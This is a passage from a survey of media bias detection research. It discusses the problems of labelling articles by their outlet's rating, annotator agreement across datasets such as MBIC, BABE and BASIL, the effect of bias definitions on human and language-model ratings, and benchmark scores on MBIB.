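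A fixed rating also doesn't reflect changes in an outlet's slant over time. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (Boxell, Conway and Longuet-Marx, 2026) used a fine-tuned RoBERTa model to estimate the slant of over nine million US newspaper articles from 2013 to 2018. USA Today began with about the same slant as the Washington Post, but after the 2016 election it matched the Wall Street Journal. BIGNEWS labels every USA Today article center and every Washington Post article left, although its articles span 21 years.

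### Learning the outlet instead of the slant

Even if every rating were right, a classifier could still learn to recognise outlets instead of slant. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this in BIGNEWS by masking outlets' names. With 11 outlets, a classifier would only have to tell them apart and memorise 11 ratings. Features such as house style often predict the label more reliably than slant, which varies from article to article. This shortcut works when the test articles come from the same outlets but fails on articles from a new one.

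In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) tested whether classifiers rely on familiarity with the outlet. They collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets on AllSides, each labelled left, center or right, and removed the names of authors and outlets. They set aside 1,200 test articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets. The training and validation data included 5,470 other articles from those 12 outlets in the random split and none in the split by outlet. Both splits used the same test articles, so any large difference in results should come from familiarity with the outlets.

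| Classifier | F1, outlets seen in training | F1, outlets held out | Accuracy, outlets seen | Accuracy, outlets held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.80 | 0.36 | 79.8% | 36.8% |
| LSTM, an older type of neural network | 0.66 | 0.32 | 66.2% | 32.3% |
| Always the most common label | 0.20 | 0.20 | 41.7% | 41.7% |

The F1 scores are averaged across the classes. On unfamiliar outlets, BERT was right less often than a program that gave every article the same label. The random split had about 17% more training articles, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. Baly and colleagues trained each model only once, and a different set of 12 outlets might have given a somewhat different result.

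They also trained BERT to identify which of 73 outlets had published an article. It was correct 80% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common outlet, so removing explicit names had clearly not hidden the source.

Baly and colleagues then tried to make the shortcut less useful. In one method, a second classifier tried to name the outlet from BERT's internal representation of the article, and training penalised BERT when it succeeded. Accuracy on the held-out outlets rose to 46.2%. The other method, triplet loss, did better, at 51.4%. It used groups of three articles: an anchor, a match with the same lean from another outlet, and a contrast with a different lean from the anchor's outlet. Training reduced this quantity:

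loss = max(distance(anchor, match) − distance(anchor, contrast) + margin, 0)

The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to the match than to the contrast by at least the margin, so articles with the same lean end up near each other regardless of source.

Every triplet must include two articles from the same outlet with different labels, so at least one of them has a label that differs from its outlet's. Only 1,080 articles in the dataset, or 3.1%, have such a label, yet Baly and colleagues drew 35,017 triplets. Each of these articles must therefore have appeared in more than 30 triplets on average. Ordinary distant supervision has no such articles, because it gives every article from an outlet the same label.

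That 3.1% is suspiciously low. Baly and colleagues describe their labels as judgments of individual articles, but the procedures they cite, such as blind surveys and editorial reviews, are the ones AllSides uses to rate outlets. Outlets may really be this consistent, but it seems more likely that most articles were just given their outlet's rating. Another of their results also suggests this. A model given only the Twitter biographies of an outlet's followers reached 62.7% accuracy, well above the best model given only the article. A model given both reached 72.0%.

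### Newer versions of the test

Boxell and colleagues repeated the comparison with RoBERTa, but labelled each article by the party of the politician who had shared it on Twitter, so articles from one outlet could carry different labels. Average accuracy over five splits, weighting both parties equally, was 83.1% when the same outlets appeared in the training and test data and 76.9% when they did not. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The classifier probably still used some clues to the outlet, but most of its accuracy carried over to outlets that were not in the training data.

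This is much better than BERT's collapse, and the labels are a plausible reason. When an outlet's articles do not all have the same label, recognising the outlet is not enough to predict the label. The two studies also differ in model, number of classes and amount of data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed.

Large language models used zero-shot are harder to test, because there is no training set from which to hold out an outlet. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B beat the 51.4% accuracy that Baly and colleagues reached with triplet loss. But it describes the data as having two balanced classes, biased and neutral, while the earlier result was for three. Random guessing would score about 50% on two balanced classes, so beating 51.4% on them would show little.

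A prompted model may also have learned an outlet's reputation from its training text. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) relies on such knowledge by asking GPT-3.5 questions about named outlets. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) withheld the outlet's name from GPT models to limit this influence. This is sensible, but if BERT could identify outlets from articles without their names, a much larger model presumably can too.

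### Outlet labels against article labels

The SemEval competition tested whether outlet labels could substitute for human judgments of articles. Three annotators rated each of 1,273 articles on a five-point scale, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.5. Kiesel and colleagues kept 628 of these articles for testing. The 754,000 articles labelled by publisher came from 383 publishers, and 4,000 of these articles formed a second test set. Half the articles in each test set were hyperpartisan. Neither test set included publishers from its own training set, so a classifier trained on that set could not benefit from recognising a familiar outlet.

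Forty-two teams entered. The best accuracy was 82.2% on articles labelled by people who had read them and 70.6% on articles labelled according to their publisher. This gap is hard to interpret because most teams concentrated on the first test, but the rankings indicate that the two tests rewarded different things. The winner on article labels came eighth on publisher labels, and the winner on publisher labels came 27th on article labels. None of the top five on publisher labels made the top ten on article labels.

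The winning team trained on the small, hand-labelled set and found no way to improve its classifier with the larger set, which was labelled by outlet. Kiesel and colleagues suspect that outlet labels are wrong for the articles that would be most useful for training, such as a fair report from a hyperpartisan publisher. Those articles would help a classifier distinguish features of the slant from features of the publisher's style.

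Errors in outlet labels may not average out, even across millions of articles, so the usual argument for large sets of cheap labels is weaker here. Random errors tend to average out because nothing in the text predicts them. But errors in outlet labels follow the outlet, whose style a classifier can recognise, so with more articles from the same outlets it may only learn the errors more thoroughly.

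### Where outlet labels are good enough

A large dataset with outlet labels does help when those labels are only a first step. One SemEval team learned numerical representations of words from the large dataset before training on article labels, and its accuracy improved. The third-placed team used the large dataset only to find telling phrases. Others trained a classifier on article labels and discarded the publisher-labelled articles where the classifier disagreed with the label. This removes some wrong labels, but probably also some correct ones on difficult articles.

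Outlet labels are also reasonable for comparing outlets, or large groups of articles, because differences between individual articles tend to average out. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), ChatGPT's scores for articles were generally consistent with AllSides' ratings of their outlets. Boxell and colleagues found that when journalists changed newspapers, the slant of their articles moved 77% of the way from the old paper's average to the new one's. Some of this shift may be house style that the model misclassified as slant, but outlets do seem to influence what their journalists write.

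Boxell and colleagues analysed journalists who moved between outlets and attribute about 20% of the variation in slant between articles to the outlet. Much of the rest may be measurement error, but the outlet's rating is still a weak basis for labelling a single article.

Outlet labels are hardest to defend when a test uses them as the correct answers. Suppose a right-leaning outlet publishes 100 articles, of which 60 lean right and 40 are even-handed. A detector that classified every article correctly would score 60%, while one that just identified the outlet would score 100%. If a left-leaning outlet published 80 left-leaning articles and 20 even-handed ones, the correct detector would score 80% on them. An audit would then report a 20-point gap between left and right that came entirely from the labels.

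## How far people and models agree on what is biased

The main alternative to labeling each text with its outlet's rating is to have people read the texts and label them. A detector trained on these labels can learn only what the annotators agree on, and in the earliest crowdsourced datasets they agreed on almost nothing. Later projects gave annotators context, asked them to mark exact words, trained them for weeks or rewrote the definition of bias. Some researchers now have language models label the texts, and the same question of agreement applies to those labels.

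### Crowdworkers who agreed no better than chance

In *Annotating and Analyzing Biased Sentences in News Articles using Crowdsourcing*, Lim, Jatowt and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to judge bias in 966 sentences from 46 articles about four events, including the protests by American football players. Each worker first read a report on the same event from Reuters or Voice of America, which the researchers assumed to be fairly neutral. The report gave workers the context they needed to judge a sentence and a plainer wording to compare it with. For example, one outlet's headline referred to Trump's "attack on black athletes", while Voice of America wrote that he "clashes with sports world". Five workers then rated each sentence on a four-point scale from "neutral" to "very biased".

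Lim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The averages for the four events were between −0.08 and −0.01. Merging the four ratings into "biased" and "not biased" didn't raise agreement above chance, with kappa ranging from −0.11 to 0.00.

They suspect that some workers were simply more sensitive to bias than others. This is plausible, because kappa can be low even when annotators differ only in strictness. Suppose two annotators would rank ten sentences from most to least biased in the same order, but one flags only the worst two and the other flags the worst eight. They give the same label to four sentences, when chance would give five, so kappa is −0.2. A kappa near zero therefore doesn't prove that the workers had no shared sense of which sentences were more biased, though it does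 mean that one worker's label didn't help predict another's.

Färber, Burkard and colleagues (2020) hoped that crowdworkers would recognise particular aspects of bias more easily than bias itself. For *A Multidimensional Dataset Based on Crowdsourcing for Analyzing and Detecting News Bias*, five crowdworkers labelled each of 2,057 sentences about the Ukraine crisis for bias, hidden assumptions, subjectivity and the portrayal of governments. Agreement, measured by alpha, was −0.05 for bias and no higher than 0.11 for any aspect.

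Färber and colleagues also compared workers from Western countries with those from elsewhere, leaving out post-Soviet countries. The Western group rated 6% of sentences as biased, and the other group rated 12% as biased. Of the sentences that both groups judged, 0.4% counted as biased for both, compared with about 0.7% expected by chance at those rates. Noise alone could explain this lack of overlap, because workers in general agreed no better than chance. The difference in how often the groups saw bias is better evidence that a worker's origin matters.

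### Recording who the annotators are

Lim and colleagues thought it inappropriate to ask workers about their politics. Spinde, Rudnitckaia and colleagues (2021) asked theirs about politics, age, education and news habits, and published the answers with their dataset, *MBIC*. It has 1,700 sentences from eight American outlets. Ten crowdworkers labelled each sentence, and 784 took part in total.

The workers read instructions with examples, answered a control question and were told to leave their own preferences aside. They first highlighted any words that made a sentence biased, then labelled the whole sentence. They received a small bonus for each highlighted word that another worker had also chosen, and a small penalty for each word that nobody else had. This discourages careless highlighting, but it also rewards people for guessing what others will highlight.

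Annotators' agreement on MBIC's sentence labels had a kappa of 0.21, which is clearly better than chance, but 149 sentences had no majority label. Annotators with similar politics, especially liberals, agreed with each other more than annotators in general did. According to *Voices in a Crowd* (2024), which searches MBIC and other datasets for groups of annotators with a shared perspective, 44% of MBIC's annotators leaned left, 29% were in the center and 27% leaned right. Left-leaning annotators therefore have the most influence on a majority vote.

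MBIC also reflects the judgment of the researchers, who picked its sentences by hand. They took most of the biased examples from left-wing and right-wing outlets and used centrist outlets mainly for neutral ones. A classifier trained on MBIC could therefore partly learn to tell partisan outlets from centrist ones, as could a classifier trained on outlet labels.

### Marking the biased words

*In Plain Sight* (Fan, White and colleagues, 2019) presents BASIL, a dataset in which annotators marked the exact passages they found biased, because a label for a whole sentence doesn't show what the annotator objected to. Its 300 articles form 100 sets of three, in which Fox News, the New York Times and HuffPost cover the same event. Two annotators read each set without knowing which outlet had published which article.

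The annotators marked two kinds of bias. Lexical bias is loaded wording, such as Fox's remark that Democratic candidates "wasted no time" in demanding the Mueller report. Informational bias is a tangential or speculative detail that sways the reader even if the wording is plain. For example, the same Fox article mentioned that the candidates were also collecting supporters' email addresses. That detail would be harmless in a story about campaigning, but here it makes the demand look opportunistic. Informational bias was more common, with 1,249 marked passages compared with 478 for lexical bias.

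In Fan and colleagues' study, the two annotators seldom marked the same passages when working alone. Scoring one annotator's choices against the other's gave an F1 of 0.34 for informational bias and 0.14 for lexical bias. The annotators then discussed their choices and agreed on a final version. Their original choices matched that version much better, with F1 scores of 0.70 and 0.56, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the discussions.

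That increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the annotators' own choices went into the final version. If each had marked ten passages, with two in common, their F1 would be 0.20. If they then kept all 18 passages, each annotator would score 0.71 against the final version, even if no one had changed their mind.

In their discussions, annotators sometimes found that they had marked a policy they disliked as bias against the politician who supported it. A liberal might do this with a mention of support for an anti-abortion law, for example. Annotators also disagreed about whether a detail was relevant background. They settled this by checking the other two articles, since a detail that another outlet had included was probably relevant. This rule is sensible, but it would miss a slant that the outlets share.

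When the annotators marked overlapping passages, they nearly always agreed on whom the bias concerned and whether it was favorable (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators, was 0.92 and 0.84, respectively). They mostly disagreed about whether a passage was biased at all.

### What training changed

The cleanest evidence on annotator training comes from BABE, because its annotators relabelled the 1,700 sentences from MBIC. *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (Spinde, Plank and colleagues, 2021) describes the eight annotators as experts, meaning people with at least six months' experience in the field and special training. All were master's students, in subjects such as computer science and psychology.

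The students followed much longer guidelines than crowdworkers usually get. During each annotator's first three weeks, the group met weekly to discuss labels everyone had submitted beforehand. The team kept only the labels that annotators could explain, and discarded all of one annotator's work for this reason. The students labelled about 40 sentences an hour, and the project cost roughly €10,000.

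On the same sentences, alpha was 0.21 for the crowd and 0.39 for the trained students. The students labelled 44% of the sentences as biased, compared with the crowd's 60%, and marked 1,530 words as biased, down from 3,283. Their training taught them to separate bias from language that is merely polarising, and the crowd may have counted both. Five of the eight students then labelled another 2,000 sentences, and alpha for all 3,700 was 0.40.

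Training may have helped the students notice loaded words that untrained readers miss, but it may also have taught them one research team's view of what counts as bias. Alpha can't be used to tell these effects apart, and discarding an annotator who couldn't justify their labels would probably raise it in either case. The alpha of 0.40 is still far below the customary minimum of 0.67.

*Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (Lin, Li and Wong, 2023) reports agreement of 0.59 among annotators with a background in journalism, who labelled sets of three Chinese-language articles about the same Covid-19 story. The annotators practised on examples and discussed the results before starting, and an outside expert decided the final labels. They identified some kinds of bias more mechanically. For omissions, they listed the parties with a stake in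 the story and checked whether an article had left out one that the others included. That rule may have improved agreement as much as the training did.

| Dataset | Annotators per text | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues | 5 crowdworkers | kappa −0.08 to −0.01 |
| Färber and colleagues | 5 crowdworkers | alpha −0.05 |
| MBIC | 10 crowdworkers | kappa 0.21 |
| BASIL | 2 annotators, before discussion | F1 0.14 (lexical), 0.34 (informational) |
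| BABE | 8 trained students | alpha 0.39 |
| Chinese Covid-19 news | At least 2, with a journalism background | kappa 0.59 |

Only MBIC and BABE share their sentences, so the other differences could come from the texts or the task.

### The same articles under 24 definitions

Annotators may also disagree because they have different ideas of bias in mind. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel and colleagues tested the effect of changing the definition while keeping the articles the same. They recruited 354 people in the United States whose politics, age and gender roughly matched the census. Each person read six of 300 news articles and rated each one for linguistic, gender, political and context bias. Ratings from 1 to 6 showed how strongly the person agreed that the article contained that bias.

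For each of the four kinds of bias, the team chose three concepts from earlier research and wrote a short and a long definition of each, for 24 definitions in total. The long versions added explanation and examples without changing the concept. Each participant saw only one definition per kind of bias, so nobody could compare different definitions of the same kind.

The three definitions of gender bias described different faults. The first was about visibility, as when an article quotes six male experts and its only women are "local residents". The second was about stereotyped descriptions, and the third about irrelevant attention to looks or family, such as a paragraph on a lawyer's red dress. An article could easily have one of these faults without the others. Political bias could likewise mean praising or blaming one side, covering the two sides' problems unevenly, or framing a story in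 a way that pushes readers towards one interpretation.

Even people with the same definition often disagreed. Agreement (alpha) was 0.56 for political bias, 0.18 for context bias, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. The overall figure was 0.39, higher than three of the four, probably because it also counts agreement that the articles contained more context bias than gender bias (the average ratings were 3.61 and 2.12).

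These figures rest on few raters. Most article-definition pairs had only one, so Wessel and colleagues calculated alpha from the 15% that had two to four. The 95% confidence interval for gender bias runs from −0.04 to 0.24, which includes 0, the level of agreement expected by chance.

The figure for gender bias also depends on the choice of articles. The team selected articles to vary in topic and in the political leaning of the outlet, but not in gender bias. If few of them contained much gender bias, small differences in personal judgment would dominate the score. The RedditBias annotators reached an agreement of 0.65 on comments that researchers had found by searching for stereotypes. The 0.11 therefore shows that people disagree about gender bias in ordinary news, where it is often faint or absent, but they might agree well on blatant cases.

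Changing the concept in the definition shifted the ratings for all four kinds of bias. The effect was largest for linguistic bias, where ratings averaged 3.77 when the definition concerned loaded words, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that hides who did something, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. For gender bias, people given the visibility definition rated articles about 0.3 points higher than the others did. The definition's length mattered only for linguistic bias, where long definitions raised the average from 3.24 to 3.50.

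The concept accounted for 4.4% of the variation in human ratings of linguistic bias, 1.1% for gender bias and less than half a percent for the other two kinds. Most of the variation came from differences between articles and between people, so Wessel and colleagues' description of the concept as "a primary driver of annotation divergence" seems too strong for the human ratings. But a shift in the average rating still matters for a dataset, because it can move many borderline articles between "not biased" and "biased". For every kind except context bias, articles in the middle of the scale were also the most sensitive to the definition.

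### How language models responded to the definitions

Wessel and colleagues also had four language models rate all 300 articles under all 24 definitions. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are commercial models, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B are small open models. The table shows the largest difference in average rating between any two concepts.

| Raters | Linguistic bias | Gender bias | Political bias | Context bias |
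|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

When the definition of bias changed, the models' ratings shifted more than people's did, by up to four times as much. Llama was the exception on gender bias, because it gave almost every article the lowest rating whatever the definition. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring a general idea of bias to the task, so a definition of stereotyping may also make them think of visibility, while models follow the wording more literally.

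The procedure may also explain part of the difference. Each person rated an article for all four kinds of bias, so thinking it was politically slanted could easily affect their other ratings and blur the effect of any one definition. The models received each definition in a separate query.

The models' ratings were also lower, averaging between 2.09 and 2.45 against 3.11 for people. GPT-4o and Claude agreed closely on which articles were more biased, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82, but correlations between models and people were only 0.26 to 0.51. Part of this gap is unavoidable because only about seven people rated each article, under different definitions, and even a perfect rater would correlate imperfectly with such noisy averages. Still, agreement between GPT-4o's and Claude's labels is little evidence that readers agree with either.

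The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to agreement, as it hardly changed even when their ratings did. Among the human participants, confident ones gave more extreme ratings, but Wessel and colleagues found no sign that they agreed more closely with one another. Giving confident annotators more weight could therefore make labels more extreme without making them more reliable.

Other models might behave differently, particularly larger and newer ones. The raters were all Americans, and they spent 41% less time on their sixth article than on their first, although their ratings did not drift. The three concepts for each kind of bias were deliberately very different, so two research teams with similar definitions should expect smaller differences.

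### Whether the annotators' politics matter

Wessel and colleagues found that participants' politics and attitudes to gender had almost no effect on their ratings, and estimated each effect to be smaller than 0.10 points on the six-point scale. If this limit applies to each step on their eight-point political scale, as is usually the case in such statistical models, people at opposite ends could still differ by up to 0.7 points.

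This appears to contradict the hostile media phenomenon and the pattern of agreement in MBIC. *EVINCE* (2024) describes another apparent counterexample, a 2016 study by Budak and colleagues whose annotators identified as Democrats or Republicans. Republicans often saw reports on Republican scandals as biased against their party, while Democrats considered the same reports neutral.

The findings may be compatible, because the studies addressed different questions. Wessel and colleagues report whether conservatives gave higher or lower ratings than liberals across all articles. For example, if liberals rated bias at 4 in right-leaning articles and 2 in left-leaning ones, conservatives did the reverse, and half the articles leaned each way, both groups would average 3. Politics would seem to have no effect even though the groups disagreed about every article. Wessel and colleagues drew their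 articles from left, center and right outlets, so opposite reactions could largely cancel out. They do not report testing whether the effect of a reader's politics depends on the article's slant, which is the test needed to detect such reactions.

MBIC's comparison can detect this pattern because it measures whether people agree on the same sentences. But a political group may agree more for reasons other than politics. Liberals in the sample might have been more alike in education, for example. BASIL's evidence is the researchers' account of their annotators' discussions, which illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

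The task may also matter. Wessel and colleagues gave everyone a specific definition and a whole article, while MBIC's annotators saw single sentences without their source. A clear definition might reduce the influence of people's politics on their judgments. Alpha for political bias was 0.56, so people of mixed politics agreed moderately well on which articles were politically biased. Agreement would have been much lower if partisans had usually seen bias only in the other side's articles, so opposite reactions may exist in these data but can't be the main pattern.

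Annotators don't always find bias mainly on the other side. In *DpgMedia2019* (2019), a dataset of Dutch news, nearly half the annotators described themselves as left-leaning and about 20% as right-leaning. Yet when they gave an article a political direction, they most often chose "progressive". The articles may have leaned that way, and without an independent measure of their slant, we can't tell whether the annotators' politics influenced their labels.

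These results are harder to reconcile because researchers have no standard way of measuring how people perceive bias. Media Bias Research's *Do You Think It's Biased?* notes this problem and lists political beliefs, age, education and knowledge of the subject among the influences on that perception. Lim and colleagues also found signs that knowledge matters. Workers who already knew about an event agreed with each other more than those who didn't, although only a few workers had heard of the events.

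### Training a detector on labels from language models

Labelling articles with language models is much cheaper than having trained students do it. *Decoding News Bias* used GPT-4o mini to label 9,790 articles in about six hours, or 27 a minute. The important question is whether a detector trained on such labels is as good as one trained on human labels.

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) compared human and model judgments of loaded wording. They collected about 400,000 sentences from outlets whose political category AllSides and Ad Fontes agree on. Only about one news sentence in ten contains this kind of bias, so they used an existing classifier to estimate which sentences did. They then selected 64,712 sentences, split equally among five political categories, with an estimated half of each category biased.

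Three open models (Zephyr 7B, OpenChat 3.5 and Llama 2 13B) labelled these sentences by majority vote. The prompt for each sentence included up to eight similar sentences that BABE's annotators had labelled, with explanations written by GPT-4. Horych and colleagues then removed sentences until exactly half in every political category were labelled biased, which left 48,330.

They trained one RoBERTa classifier on about 34,000 of these sentences and another on about 3,000 human-labelled sentences from BABE, and compared the two using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). MCC takes into account true and false positives and true and false negatives. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

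| Training labels | MCC on BABE | MCC on BASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 34,000 sentences | 0.662 | 0.205 |
| People, 3,000 sentences | 0.678 | 0.174 |
| Language models, 3,000 sentences | 0.638 | 0.201 |

The classifier trained on model labels did about as well on BABE as the one trained on human labels, and slightly better on BASIL. Both did poorly on BASIL, partly because Horych and colleagues counted informational bias as "not biased" but the classifiers often flagged it. With equal amounts of training data, human labels gave better results on BABE, but model labels are cheap enough to collect in much larger numbers.

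The models' labels depended partly on human ones. The prompts contained human-labelled sentences from BABE, and the researchers had also used BABE to choose the models. The model labels therefore reflected some of the students' idea of bias, which should help on BABE's test sentences. The results show that a few human labels can be very useful, but not that researchers can do without them.

Horych and colleagues also tested how altering a sentence affected the classifiers' labels. In three of the tests, the alteration should not have changed the label.

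| Test | Trained on human labels | Trained on model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual sentences get "not biased" | 95.1% | 96.4% |
| Label stays the same with another location | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| Label stays the same with a pronoun instead of a name | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Label stays the same with another minority | 89.5% | 85.2% |
| Label becomes "biased" when loaded words are added | 41.3% | 66.4% |

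The classifier trained on model labels did worse on all three tests. The differences for locations and pronouns are small, and since the team trained each classifier only once, another run might give different results. The minority test results are more troubling for both classifiers. One example replaces Buddha with Christ in a harmless sentence about religious significance. The classifier trained on model labels changed its label after such swaps about 15% of the time, and the other did so about 10% of the time. Neither would be safe to use on coverage of minorities without further checks.

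The classifier trained on model labels was much better at detecting added words such as "shockingly". This may be partly because it flags more sentences overall. On BABE, it caught 81% of the biased sentences, compared with 77% for the other classifier, but only 88% of the sentences it flagged were biased, compared with 92% for the other.

A majority vote among models helps only when they make different mistakes. *Two Wrongs, No Right* reports on three models that labelled political discussions. All three underestimated the share of anti-abortion texts by 24 to 40 percentage points and labelled too many texts neutral. A vote among these models would have kept the error. None of the four prompting methods worked for every model. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2025) found that the quality of model labels was generally high but varied greatly between tasks, even within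 one dataset. They recommend checking model labels against human labels for each task, though this check is only as reliable as the human labels.

### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

Most of these datasets use a majority vote to turn several opinions into one label, which treats disagreement as noise. Annotators misread sentences, get tired or click at random, and other people's answers can correct their mistakes. If five annotators each have a 70% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. With nine annotators, this rises to 90%.

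BABE's results give this view some support. If the disagreement in MBIC had come entirely from fixed differences in values, a few weeks of training would probably not have raised alpha from 0.21 to 0.39. BASIL's annotators also withdrew some of their labels once they realised they had marked a policy they disliked. Preserving those first labels as a distinct point of view would make little sense.

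Some researchers argue instead that some disagreement reflects real differences between readers. Wessel and colleagues cite several studies in which people's identity and politics predicted their answers to subjective questions, and others in which disagreement reflected ambiguity in the text. *Hate Personified* (2024) describes variation in hate speech labels as unavoidable and points to research that models diverse opinions instead of settling on one. *Voices in a Crowd* applies a similar idea to MBIC by looking for clusters of annotators who share a perspective.

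If the differences are real, adding more annotators from the same pool won't help. Suppose 80% of left-leaning people, 50% of those in the center and 20% of right-leaning people consider a sentence biased. With MBIC's mix of annotators, about 55% would call it biased, so its label would be "biased". If the numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning annotators were swapped, about 45% would, and the label would be "not biased". A larger sample would only make the label more likely to reflect the pool's politics. Recruiting equal numbers from each side would be fairer, but a single label would still hide the disagreement between them.

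Datasets can preserve disagreement by storing every annotator's answer. A detector could then predict what share of readers would consider a sentence biased, or make a separate prediction for each political group. This requires many annotators per text and information about who they are, which few datasets have. Storing every answer would also preserve careless answers along with sincere ones. A newspaper deciding whether to rewrite a sentence would still have to choose which readers' objections to act on.

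Which approach is better depends partly on what the labels are for. Wessel and colleagues cite work on hate speech by Röttger and colleagues that distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which people give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a given rule. Researchers studying how the public perceives news need descriptive annotation, and disagreement is part of the result. Checking whether articles follow a newspaper's style guide requires prescriptive annotation, and disagreement then usually means that someone made a mistake or that the rule is unclear. MBIC mixed the two, since its makers wanted to learn how the public perceives bias but told annotators to follow the instructions and ignore their own preferences.

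Researchers could measure how much of the disagreement is noise by showing annotators some items twice. If people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, most of the disagreement is noise. If they repeat their own answers but still differ from one another, the differences are probably real. Wessel and colleagues couldn't do this because each participant rated every article only once, but they suggest that future studies include hidden repeats.

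## How well classifiers and language models score

Published F1 scores for detecting media bias range from 0.12 to 0.93. Much of that range comes from differences in the texts, the labels and how F1 was calculated, and the labels affect a score as much as the detector does.

### The 2023 baselines on MBIB

In 2023, Wessel and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the full version of MBIB: ConvBERT, BART, ELECTRA, GPT-2 and a RoBERTa model pre-trained on tweets. All five are very small by current standards. The table shows the best score among them on each task.

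| Task | Pooled F1 | Dataset-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.890 | 0.731 |
| Racial bias | 0.877 | 0.617 |
| Gender bias | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| Text-level context bias | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| Linguistic bias | 0.713 | 0.766 |
| Political bias | 0.704 | 0.711 |
| Cognitive bias | 0.704 | 0.500 |
| Fake news | 0.681 | 0.753 |

Scores differed widely between tasks but little between models, except that GPT-2 scored lower than the others on most tasks. Wessel and colleagues concluded that hate speech, racial bias and gender bias are easier to detect than cognitive and political bias.

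For racial bias, that conclusion depends on how the score is calculated. The dataset-averaged score is 26 points lower than the pooled score, and lower than the score for political bias. Gender bias scores above 0.82 with either method, so MBIB's gender task is easier than its political task. This doesn't show that gender bias is easier to detect than political bias, because the two tasks have almost nothing in common except their format.

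The gender task consists mostly of short social media posts, many of them openly sexist, and a few words are often enough to identify a sexist post. The best pooled score came from the model pre-trained on tweets, so exposure to social media language may have helped. The political task consists almost entirely of news articles labeled by outlet, so a detector that judged every article correctly would still lose points when an article differed from its outlet's label.

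Outlet labels may not be the whole explanation, though. ConvBERT had the best political score under both formulas, with a pooled F1 of 0.704 and an average of 0.711 across the three political datasets. Its F1 on BIGNEWS must have been close to the pooled score, so its scores on the other two datasets, the SemEval texts and Reddit comments that people had labelled one by one, must have averaged about 0.71, which is hardly better. But more than 99% of its training texts came from BIGNEWS, so it had little chance to learn what the other two required.

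A fair comparison would use the same texts for both kinds of bias. In the 2026 experiment with 24 definitions, people rated the same news articles for both and agreed far more about political bias than about gender bias. Gender bias may well be harder to detect in ordinary news, since a detector can't reliably predict a label that readers don't agree on.

### GPT-3.5 on the gender task

Wen and Younes (2024) compared zero-shot GPT-3.5 with fine-tuned versions of BART, ConvBERT and GPT-2 on six MBIB tasks, which did not include political bias. On 8,020 gender texts, GPT-3.5 had a pooled F1 of 0.49, while the fine-tuned models scored between 0.82 and 0.83. Averaged across datasets, the scores were 0.59 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.78 for the fine-tuned models.

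Wen and Younes asked ChatGPT to write three prompts per task, tried each on 60 labelled examples and kept the most effective one. For gender bias, they used a prompt instructing the model to consider the text's "overall message or theme" and to evaluate whether it "perpetuates any harmful stereotypes or reinforces gender roles". They also instructed the model to answer with a 1 or a 0.

GPT-3.5 labeled many unbiased texts as biased. One text complained about having to listen to "a Yankee voice commentating on football", and the model called it biased, saying it assumed that football commentary is a male field. Wen and Younes suspect that the model had learned to associate certain words with stereotypes. But the model's explanation also closely follows the prompt, which told it to look for anything that reinforces gender roles. A person given that instruction can find a strained reading of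 almost any remark about football.

The annotators had judged whether a comment expressed a negative stereotype in RedditBias, whether a text was sexist in content or phrasing in "Call me sexist, but", and how they perceived gender in a text in RtGender. No single prompt could match all of these questions. Wen and Younes decided against adding labelled examples, partly because examples from one dataset might conflict with the labels in another.

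The other results also suggest that scores depend on what the prompt asks. GPT-3.5 came closest to the fine-tuned models on text-level context bias, scoring 0.74 against their 0.76 to 0.79. The prompt for that task asked about loaded and emotional language, which suited the data because most of MBIB's texts for it are Reddit posts labelled for abuse. GPT-3.5 did worst on cognitive bias, scoring 0.24 against 0.66 to 0.67. The prompt for that task asked whether the author was objective, but the labels came from outlet ratings and fact-checkers' verdicts.

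GPT-3.5 was asked a different question from the annotators, but it also made mistakes that the wording can't explain. The football complaint, for example, is about an accent and isn't sexist under any reasonable definition. It is unclear how much each problem affected the score because Wen and Younes report F1 without precision or recall. If half the test texts were biased, flagging every text would have scored 0.67, so GPT-3.5 must also have missed many biased texts to score only 0.49. If a third were biased, flagging every text would have scored 0.50, so false alarms alone could explain the result. Giving the model each dataset's own annotation instructions would be a better test.

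### Llama 3 on the political task

Sar and Roy (2024) tried three prompts with Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, on MBIB's political task. The model scored 0.688 with a plain instruction and 0.675 when eight labelled examples were added. With a longer prompt containing two worked examples and a list of rules, it scored 0.706. Sar and Roy call this last result on par with the fine-tuned ConvBERT from 2023, which scored 0.711.

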